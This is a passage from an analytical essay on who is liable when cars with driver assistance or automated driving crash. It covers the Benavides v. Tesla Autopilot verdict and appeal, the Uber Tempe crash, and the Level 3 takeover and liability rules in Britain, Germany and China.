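Shortly before the junction, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated reason. A car at 62 mph covers 46 metres in that time but needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so even a driver who braked at that rate the instant the alert appeared would have hit the Tahoe, though at a lower speed.

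A driver watching the road would have had much longer to start braking. McGee, who told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking," accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). Subtracting the stopping distance leaves 241 metres, or nearly nine seconds.

He had not been looking on many earlier trips either. In the three months he owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume driving on Autopilot, which took two and a half minutes on average. On the last drive, he had already been locked out once and received five audible warnings, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

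The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the accelerator is 20% pressed, and that McGee had not pressed it further than that. They disputed whether his acceleration had temporarily disabled Autopilot's control of speed and the automatic emergency brakes by the time the car reached the junction. They also disputed what he expected of the car. He testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

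### Four alleged defects

The plaintiffs said that Tesla had left out, or made too weak, the restriction on where the system runs, the check on the driver, the response to an obstacle and the warnings. These correspond closely to the parts of an intervention protocol. Tesla (2025) answered each point in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict.

| Part of the protocol | What the plaintiffs wanted | Tesla's reply |
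|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Software that refuses to run on roads like this one | Industry guidance left that choice to the driver |
| Driver monitoring | A camera on the driver, and longer lockouts | Steering-wheel sensors were normal, and McGee's hands were on the wheel |
| Collision response | A warning or braking for the obstacles the car detected | No 2019 car would have stopped, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |
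| Warnings | Clearer notice of what Autopilot could not do | The danger was obvious, and McGee ignored the warnings he had |

#### Restricting the road

Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The car's navigation could identify the class of road, and the software already used that information to limit the car's speed. The software also prevented Autopilot from engaging if a door was open, the seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off, so Tesla did not leave every decision to the driver. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for.

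Tesla replied that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and that only the Cadillac CT6 used maps to restrict where it worked. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which arguably called for tighter limits. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, counted at least two manufacturers that restricted their systems. Either count is better evidence of what was usual in 2019 than of what was safe, and Tesla stated in its own manual that this road was unsuitable.

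#### Watching the driver

According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. That supports Tesla's claim that the monitoring worked as designed, but it also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, because the sensor registered an engaged driver while McGee was feeling around on the floor for a phone. Only four models at the time used a camera to watch the driver, so Tesla could fairly say it was following common practice.

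Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each lockout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have been suspended that day or have paid more attention to avoid a suspension. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could say whether he would have had access to Autopilot on 25 April. Judge Beth Bloom called the objection persuasive but left the jury to weigh it. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself, which made it hard for the company to argue that it had seen no evidence such a policy would change behaviour.

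Moore relied partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which are weak evidence for a claim about deterrence. The car's log is better evidence because it records the driver restarting Autopilot within minutes of each lockout. He would clearly have disliked losing it for a week.

#### Responding to the obstacle

Tesla's defence is strongest on automatic braking. In 2019, carmakers designed it to prevent a car from rear-ending another vehicle in its own lane. The Tahoe was off the road, side-on, in the dark. Tesla tested the top-rated 2019 cars and reported that none would have avoided the crash. It said that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. It also explained that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data to develop future features and cannot operate the brakes. Moore conceded that he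 had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

This did not defeat the claim, because in Florida a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without identifying a better design. Tesla can still ask the jury to judge the car by the technology of its time. An ordinary buyer knows nothing about shadow mode, and might well expect a car to beep when it has detected a parked vehicle ahead. A mistaken beep is also less dangerous than mistaken braking, although drivers learn to ignore a car that beeps too often.

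#### Warning the driver

Florida law does not require a manufacturer to warn of an obvious danger, and driving without looking is obviously dangerous. It is less obvious that a car that steers itself smoothly along a road will continue straight through the junction at the end. Tesla replied that McGee never read the manual, so a better one would not have helped him. That defeats a complaint about the manual, but not one about alerts in the car.

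The accounts of those alerts differ. In its motion, Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. According to the order, McGee received only one more alert after the message about cruise-control braking, when Autopilot aborted. Both accounts can be true if the other warnings came in the nine seconds before that message. In that case, he received those reminders to pay attention more than a minute before the crash, and they did not tell him about the junction.

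The jury also heard how Tesla had described Autopilot. A company commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, but the test concerns what an ordinary consumer would expect, so the judge admitted some of Elon Musk's general statements about Autopilot. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Most people evidently knew it couldn't, but like McGee, they might still have overestimated how much it would do.

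### Whether the design caused the crash

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that it was therefore not liable even if its car was defective. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have crashed in any car. They also agreed that a restriction on Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating.

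The plaintiffs needed to show only that the crash would probably not have happened with a better design. McGee used Autopilot for 84–91% of his driving time. If it had been designed not to run on Card Sound Road, he would have been steering, and someone who is steering can't search the floor for long before the car drifts. This seems to be the plaintiffs' best argument on cause. It also makes "no 2019 car would have stopped" an incomplete defence, because the claims about road limits and monitoring concern whether McGee would have been searching the floor for his phone in the first place.

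It is still an inference about one man's behaviour, and people also drop phones while driving manually. Jurors who thought it only slightly more likely than not could still have held Tesla liable, and McGee's conduct explains why they assigned him twice Tesla's share of the fault.

The 33% share of fault covers everything the jury thought Tesla did wrong. Tesla says that nobody can tell which of the four theories the jurors accepted, and that it should get a new trial if the evidence for any one of them was insufficient. For the same reason, other carmakers cannot use the figure to estimate what a missing camera or map restriction would cost them.

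### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued the losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's side. Under comparative fault, Tesla owes a third of that, less a fraction:

$$0.33 \times (70 + 59) = 23.10 + 19.47 = 42.57 \text{ million dollars.}$$

McGee's share would be $86.43 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial for an undisclosed amount, and Florida law does not make Tesla cover the difference.

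The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Insurance Journal reports that the plaintiffs are to split this sum. The division of fault attracted most of the attention, but it did not reduce the punitive damages, which make up 82% of the $242.57 million Tesla owes in total.

### The ruling and the appeal

On 20 February 2026 (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*), Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. The judge wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

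Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida caps punitive damages in a case like this at three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups in support of Tesla, uses only the $42.57 million of that which Tesla owes, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million.

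The Chamber relies on a 2023 tobacco case, *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*. A jury had set compensatory damages at $300,000 and found the company half responsible, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. The brief also gives the example of a defendant that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss, which would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. This is a good argument for using the lower figure. But the harm to the victims is no smaller because someone else helped cause it, and a punishment can reasonably reflect the whole harm.

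Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Tesla should owe none because it followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was not the main party at fault. The group cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow a punitive claim over another fatal Autopilot crash because the system was "state-of-the-art" and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

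McGee's record weakens this defence. Tesla's system logged 23 lockouts, and the company did little to restrict his use of the feature. But the logs do not prove that anyone responsible for the design knew about the lockouts and chose to do nothing, which is closer to what gross negligence requires.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already substantial, the punishment should perhaps only equal it. The outcomes under discussion are far apart:

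| If the appeals court upholds Tesla's liability and | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the award alone | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Caps it at three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Reduces it to equal Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removes it | None | $42.57 million |

Tesla could also win outright or get a new trial, and it has asked for lower compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July 2026. According to Electrek, they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-times limit. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce's page on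 the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

### Cases in which the operator took the blame

#### The Uber test crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB found that she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

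The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, far earlier than the operator did. But it repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking, so the car did not sound an alert or start to slow until 0.2 seconds before impact. At about 39 mph (63 km/h), it covered roughly 3.5 metres in that time, which was too short for even an attentive driver to act on the alert.

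Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

Only the operator, Vasquez, was criminally charged. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber, the developer. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

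An attentive safety driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly, so Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat. But criminal law does not divide blame by percentage as a civil jury does. Prosecutors have to prove a specific offence against each defendant, and a driver on video looking at a phone is much easier to prosecute than a series of engineering and staffing decisions by different people. In a civil trial, Herzberg's family could have presented the one-second delay and the missing second crew member as evidence, but because of the settlement, no jury decided what share of the fault to assign to them.

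#### Trials that Tesla won

Tesla won the first US trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in California in October 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree, killing him and injuring his two passengers. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Lee had been drinking. Tesla said it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on, and without proof that it was, a jury can hardly blame the system, even if it thinks the design was flawed. The Marquette article also notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases to reach trial with a victim from outside the car.

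Earlier that year another California jury had cleared Tesla after a car on Autopilot hit a kerb on a city street and injured its driver, Justine Hsu. Tesla argued that its manual warned against using the feature on city streets. It gave much the same defence in *Benavides* and lost. One notable difference among many is that the warning was addressed to Hsu herself, whereas Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a road and had never agreed to rely on McGee reading his manual.

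Drivers can also face prosecution. In 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

#### Settlements since the verdict

Most claims never reach a jury. Before the *Benavides* trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes. It has since settled other cases on confidential terms. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports a settlement in September over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a fire engine in California in 2023, and another in June over the death of a pedestrian. In the fire-engine case, the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Settlements pay families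 sooner, but they leave later courts no ruling on the design and no division of fault to consult.

### What the car's records can prove

Drivers' accounts of a crash are unreliable. McGee told officers that he braked as soon as he sat up, but according to the order, he failed to brake before the impact. Lawyers therefore want the car's data to establish whether the system was on, what it detected, what alerts it gave the driver and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

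Courts can answer only some of these questions with data from an ordinary event data recorder. Carmakers in the United States fit recorders voluntarily, but federal rules have required any recorder they fit to keep about five seconds of data from before a crash, including speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking. NHTSA decided in December 2024 to extend this to 20 seconds on later models. A five-second record would not have included the moment when McGee overrode the speed limit. The rules also do not require the recorder to store whether driver assistance was on.

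UN Regulation 157 requires more of Level 3 cars. They must log each time the system switches on or off, how the driver took over, every takeover request and its reason, every emergency manoeuvre, and the start of every fallback stop. Each entry is timestamped, and the car must be able to store 2,500 of them, or about six months of use. Such a log would show how long the driver had to respond, but not whether the driver understood the situation.

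A Level 2 system may not issue a takeover request that can be logged, so a record of where the driver was looking is more useful. In *Benavides*, Tesla's log recorded hands on the wheel, but the evidence that McGee was looking down came largely from McGee himself. If he had been less candid, the jury might not have known where he was looking.

#### Who holds the data

Under a 2015 US law, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to get them. The law does not cover the much fuller records that a carmaker may collect on its own servers. Germany goes further for highly automated cars. They must store the time and place of each change of control, and the keeper must arrange for an injured person to receive those data if they are needed for a claim. (EU product liability law also has rules on disclosing evidence.)

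The parties in *Benavides* also fought over access to the crash data. According to the Washington Post, the car had sent a file of the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file, and found its copy only after a specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer. The plaintiffs called this a cover-up.

Tesla gives a different account. Before the trial, the judge had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and the plaintiffs' experts eventually had the relevant data. The plaintiffs still called three witnesses to testify only about the data. The judge then ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew it was at fault. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, later told a reporter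 that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

If she is right, Tesla has a reasonable complaint, since punitive damages are meant to punish the conduct that caused the injury. Even on Tesla's account, though, claimants have a problem, because the company they are suing may hold the best evidence about its own design, and few families could find a specialist able to extract it from a damaged computer.

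#### Switching off just before impact

A record that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact does not clear the developer, because the system may have handed over too late for the driver to avoid the consequences of the system's driving. In *Benavides*, Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was already too close to stop with ordinary hard braking. Drivers in the takeover experiments often needed longer than that just to touch the brake.

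It is not unusual for driver assistance to switch off just before a crash. In 2022 NHTSA looked at 16 of the crashes in its Autopilot investigation and found that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report qualifying crashes if driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In its safety statistics, Tesla includes a crash in its Autopilot count if the feature switched off within five seconds before impact.

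A late abort does not prove a defect either. The system may switch off because the driver has grabbed the wheel, or because it has finally detected a situation it cannot handle. Investigators need to know both when and why the system aborted, and the data from McGee's car did not show why.

#### How far the driver pressed the pedal

Pedal data can change a case. In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had said he was using driver assistance, but Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

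Both he and McGee had a foot on the accelerator, but McGee pressed it lightly enough for Autopilot to keep steering. The driver and Autopilot were therefore both controlling the car, and each side could blame the other. Full pressure is a much clearer command from the driver, and it makes it hard to sustain a claim that Autopilot drove into the house.

It does not show whether he meant to press that pedal, since drivers sometimes hit the accelerator when they mean to brake. The woman's family could still argue that the car should have cut the power when somebody accelerated hard towards a building. They could use the NTSB's factual findings in a suit for damages, but federal law would bar both the family and Tesla from using the agency's conclusion about probable cause.

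## Road traffic laws that assign liability by who is driving

The jury in *Benavides* had to divide fault after the crash. Legislators can settle part of that question in advance by specifying which person or company is responsible for a car at each moment. Germany and Britain have passed such laws for automated driving, and China has drafted one.

Suppose again that a car follows the old painted lines into the roadworks and hits the road worker. The person in the driver's seat is sober and licensed, and switched the system on where it was allowed to run. The crash could happen while a Level 2 system is engaged, while a Level 3 system is driving normally, during the Level 3 system's takeover request, or after the time to respond to that request has run out.

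The police and prosecutors have to decide whom to punish for the way the car drove, but the worker often has to claim compensation from somebody else.

| Moment of the crash | Who answers for the driving in Britain | In Germany | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 engaged | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 engaged, no request | The company behind the system, through regulatory penalties | Driver, but only if they ignored an obvious problem | Manufacturer or importer |
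| During the takeover request | The same company | Driver, if they delayed without good reason | Manufacturer or importer |
| After the request has expired | User, unless the car mishandled the missed handover | Driver, if they could have taken over | Probably still the manufacturer or importer |
| Status of the Level 3 rules | Passed in 2024, planned for 2027 | In force since 2017 | Draft of August 2026 |

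Compensation changes much less from one moment to the next:

| System engaged | Who pays the worker first in Britain | In Germany | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Driver's insurer, if the driver was careless | Keeper's insurer, even if nobody was careless | Compulsory insurer up to its limit, then the vehicle's side |
| Level 3, with or without a request | Car's insurer, even if nobody was careless | The same, with a higher ceiling | The same |

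Whether the person in the driver's seat faces prosecution can therefore depend on a difference of a few seconds, but the worker usually claims from the same insurer either way. The insurer may then recover the money from the manufacturer.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person is the "user-in-charge" when an authorised feature is driving the car and they are in a position to take control but are not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, so if it speeds while they are reading, they are not guilty of speeding.

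Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes this company as primarily responsible for offences. That is slightly imprecise, because the Act deals with bad driving by the software mainly through fines and other regulatory measures, and nobody stands trial for careless driving in the user's place.

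The immunity can also cover someone who has just taken over. If the car has already turned the wrong way into a one-way street, a user who then takes control is not guilty of an offence that results from the turn, provided they have since driven as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver.

#### What the user still has to do

The immunity covers steering, speed, signals and lights, but not the user's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user still commits an offence. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the road-safety advisory body PACTS, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control when the car signals for it among the user's responsibilities in its glossary. The user is also liable for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is stopped if they choose to leave it. Ministers can clarify by regulation how older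 traffic laws apply to users, which may be necessary for rules such as the ban on holding a phone.

A user who tampers with the car so that the feature runs outside its authorised roads loses the immunity. Someone who climbs into the back seat also seems to lose it, because the immunity depends on being a user-in-charge and they no longer fit that definition. The Act still treats them as the driver until someone else takes their place or the feature disengages.

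#### The transition demand

Under the Act, a takeover request is a "transition demand", and the time allowed for answering it is the "transition period". The Act does not specify how long this period must be, but the conditions for authorising a car must ensure that the user can notice the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control, and that the car continues to drive safely in the meantime.

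The user's immunity ends when the period ends, unless the offence results from the car failing to meet its requirements for dealing safely with a user who has not responded. For example, the user remains immune if the car should have stopped before the cones but drove on.

A user who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. To rely on the exception, the user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Both the immunity and the exception depend on exact times, so the user may need the car's log, which the company responsible for the driving may hold.

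#### The insurer pays first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the user was careless or the software defective. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A victim who was partly at fault, such as a worker who had stepped outside the traffic cones, could still lose a share of the damages.

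The rule also covers an injured person in the driver's seat, whom ordinary liability insurance would not compensate for a crash they caused. However, the insurer owes that person nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. The policy may also exclude harm to an insured person who altered the software without permission or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

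After a transition demand expires, the insurer probably still has to pay on the same basis, because a car making a fallback stop is still driving itself. If the user takes the wheel and then hits the worker, the claim is more likely to depend on ordinary negligence.

#### When it takes effect

The 2018 rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as capable of driving themselves. When Parliament passed the 2024 Act, no vehicles had been listed and the user-in-charge provisions were not in force. The government plans to start the system in the second half of 2027, and it opened a call for evidence on the detailed regulations in December 2025. It also needs a statement of safety principles, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Until the system starts, a British driver who relies on a Level 3 feature has no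 special immunity.

### Germany's driver who may look away

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered Level 3 automated driving systems since 2017. A person who switches on such a system is still legally the driver, even when they are not steering. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended.

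This rule allows a driver to read email but not to sleep. It is less clear whether the driver may wear headphones or watch a film so absorbing that they are slow to look up. In the roadworks crash, a driver who got no request to take over and no obvious sign of trouble has a good defence, because the law allowed them not to watch the cones.

The German statute has no equivalent of the British deadline. "Without delay" means without blameworthy delay, so whether a driver is at fault depends on the situation. A driver who finishes reading a paragraph before looking up may be at fault four seconds into a ten-second request, while one who looks up at once but cannot make sense of the scene may be blameless even after twelve seconds. The German rule is fairer to individuals, but its outcomes are harder to predict.

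#### Three possible defendants

The worker's easiest claim is against the car's keeper, the person or company that runs it at their own expense, usually the owner. The keeper is strictly liable for death, injury or damage arising from the operation of the car, except in cases of force majeure. The worker can claim directly on the keeper's compulsory insurance without having to find out which system was on.

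The statute caps this strict liability at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the harm. The cap does not apply to claims based on proven negligence.

The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. This reverses the usual burden of proof and makes the record of the takeover request important. A log showing that the car never issued a request gives the driver most of the evidence they need. If the request was active for ten seconds and nobody touched the wheel, the driver will have to explain why they did not respond.

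The manufacturer is separately liable under product liability law, but the worker has little reason to prove a defect when the keeper's insurer will pay anyway. The insurer is therefore more likely than the worker to bring a claim against the manufacturer.

An injured driver may be worse off than in Britain. The keeper's strict liability does not cover people who were operating the vehicle, and the law still counts the Level 3 user as its driver. Without insurance for their own injuries, drivers would probably have to bring the product liability claim themselves.

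### China's court guidance and draft law

#### A drunk driver in the passenger seat

In the early hours of 13 September 2025, a man named Wang left his housing estate by car after drinking. He switched on the car's Level 2 system, used an illegal accessory to defeat its driver monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. Within 22 minutes the car had stopped near his destination. It was blocking the road, and passers-by called the police. The court sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580).

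In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court made an assisted driving case a guiding case so that courts would decide similar cases in the same way. Under its rule, the system does not replace the driver, who keeps full responsibility for safe driving even after leaving the driver's seat (Xinhua, *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech*, 2026).

Nobody was hurt, so the case did not concern compensation. It was also an easy case. *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (魏, 2026) reports that the court wanted to settle whether switching on driver assistance affects a drunk driver's guilt. The answer gives little guidance on a sober driver who was watching the road when the car swerved without warning.

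Internet Info Agency (2026) reports a case from Jiangsu province in which a drunk driver did cause injuries. He slept for more than 100 kilometres before the car stopped in a motorway lane, and two other vehicles were involved in a rear-end collision. He received the same detention and fine as Wang and also had to pay compensation.

The driver is liable for traffic violations a Level 2 car commits while its software is in control. In *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a roundtable in the newspaper 法治日报, a former prosecutor explains that if the software runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and penalty points, and current law has no way to transfer them to the carmaker. The same article reports that 70.5% of new cars sold in China in 2026 had Level 2 systems.

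#### When the driver and the car are both at fault

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law and does not create new law. Under the opinions, a claimant generally has to prove fault, partly because the court feared that stricter liability would discourage a young industry. Product defects are an exception, because Chinese law already makes manufacturers liable for them without fault.

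For cars, the opinions start from the ordinary rules on traffic accidents. They confirm that a victim can claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash, and that a buyer can claim over misleading advertising of what the system can do. If a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's fault both contributed to the crash, the victim can sue the driver and the manufacturer or seller together.

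Suppose the worker is still owed 1 million yuan after the compulsory insurance has paid, and the court assigns 60% of the liability to a driver who was asleep and 40% to a manufacturer whose system failed to warn him. The driver owes 600,000 yuan and the manufacturer 400,000. Neither has to cover the other's share, so if the driver has no money and too little insurance, the worker may never collect the full 600,000. If the court cannot determine their shares, the driver and manufacturer owe equal amounts under the Civil Code provision that the opinions cite.

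The worker also has to prove the defect. 法治日报 advises people to ask the carmaker early to preserve its logs, and to ask the police or the court to order their release if it refuses.

#### The draft chapter on automated vehicles

A revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which is not yet binding, had its first reading on 25 August 2026. It would address automated vehicles in national law for the first time, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. The legislature took comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

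In *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, the rules for ordinary cars also apply to cars that only assist the driver and to cars whose automated driving is switched off. If automated driving is active when a violation occurs, the manufacturer or importer must deal with it. A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with its system has to prove that.

The draft leaves government departments to decide how to deal with violations. An ordinary violation by a driver would carry a fine of 50 to 200 yuan (about $7 to $29), a trivial amount for a carmaker. The draft also provides a power to suspend unsafe systems, which would matter much more to a carmaker.

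Separate articles govern compensation and largely keep the present arrangement, so this chapter does not make the manufacturer pay for every crash. The compulsory insurer pays first, and the vehicle's side then owes the rest to a pedestrian who was not at fault. If the vehicle's side was also not at fault, it owes no more than 10%. The draft does not specify whether a software error counts as the fault of the vehicle's side. If it does not, a worker hit by a Level 3 car whose driver did nothing wrong might have to bring a defect claim against the manufacturer to recover most of the loss.

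The chapter also does not require the driver to take over when asked, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Responsibility for violations depends on whether the system is active, and the system is still active while it waits for the driver to respond or brings the car to a stop. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that China's draft technical standard would require a Level 3 car to stop safely if the driver ignores the request. A literal reading of the draft law would therefore leave the manufacturer responsible for a violation even after the request had expired, though the later regulations could change that.

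### What a driver can be expected to foresee

To convict someone of causing death or injury by negligence, a court generally has to find that they should have foreseen the risk. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, ask how specific that foresight has to be. If knowing that automated cars sometimes crash is enough, everyone who switches one on meets the requirement. If the driver should have foreseen the particular failure, such as software following old lane markings instead of new traffic cones, hardly anyone could be guilty, because even the engineers may not have predicted it.

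A fairer test is whether the driver had reason to expect this kind of failure and was supposed to guard against it. A Level 2 driver is there to catch what the system misses, and knows, or should know, that it misses things. The driver need not have been able to predict which cone it would miss. Wang is an extreme example because he deliberately defeated the system's safeguard.

At Level 3, the law permits the driver to look away, so a prosecutor can hardly argue that the driver should have foreseen an error they were allowed not to watch for. But the driver can still foresee that a request to take over may come at any time, so it is reasonable to blame a driver who takes a sleeping pill before setting off.

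Some people would avoid the problem by requiring constant human supervision. Giannini and Kwik call this a crude fix because it ignores the limits of human attention and often cancels the benefit of automating the task. They would rather train and license users. Training could make it fairer to expect drivers to know a system's limits, but the experiments on vigilance and complacency suggest it would not keep them alert.

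Chinese scholars disagree about how much to ask of the person in the driver's seat. 皮, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that under current law, someone who does not take over from an automated car, or takes over too late to change the outcome, has not committed the crime of causing a traffic accident. He would put criminal responsibility mainly on manufacturers that refuse to manage the safety of their systems. 郭 (2025), in *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑*, would legally require drivers to take over and to stay fit to do so. The duty to stay fit seems more useful, because drivers can control whether they stay awake but not whether they understand a confusing scene in three seconds.

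If the driver is not to blame, there may be no one to prosecute. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, expect victims to have a criminal case less often as cars take over more of the driving. They point out that some countries, including Germany, do not accept that a company can commit a crime, and they want the EU to add rules on criminal liability to its technical standards. Their proposal is most persuasive when a company knew of a danger and kept selling the system. When everyone took reasonable care and the software still failed, the victim needs compensation, and a conviction would add little.

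### When the deadline comes too soon

The British deadline provides certainty, but drivers vary in how quickly they can resume control. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, one driver with a magazine took almost 21 seconds, though there was no emergency.

Suppose regulators approve a transition period of ten seconds and a particular user needs twelve. The car is travelling at 95 km/h and starts a fallback stop at ten seconds, braking at 4 m/s². In the next two seconds it covers

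$$26.4 \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 2^2 \approx 45 \text{ metres.}$$

For those 45 metres, the user has lost the immunity and is not yet driving.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because losing the immunity does not make the user guilty. To prove careless driving, prosecutors would still have to show that the user fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver, and the Act does not attribute the car's behaviour to a user who did not cause it. If the car breached its requirements by failing to stop safely, the user remains immune.

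Such a law still applies when the car does exactly what regulators approved and someone gets hurt. For example, the car may stop in a lane of moving traffic, and a motorcyclist may run into the back of it. The user then has to defend a twelve-second response in court, although its only fault may be that other people respond faster.

A user who takes over in time can still lose the immunity, because it depends on when the alleged offence took place, not on when the user took over. On a literal reading, someone who takes the wheel after nine seconds and hits the worker at eleven is not immune, even if the car had left them no good option. A court should compare such a user with a careful driver who had looked up two seconds earlier, rather than with one who had been watching the road all along.

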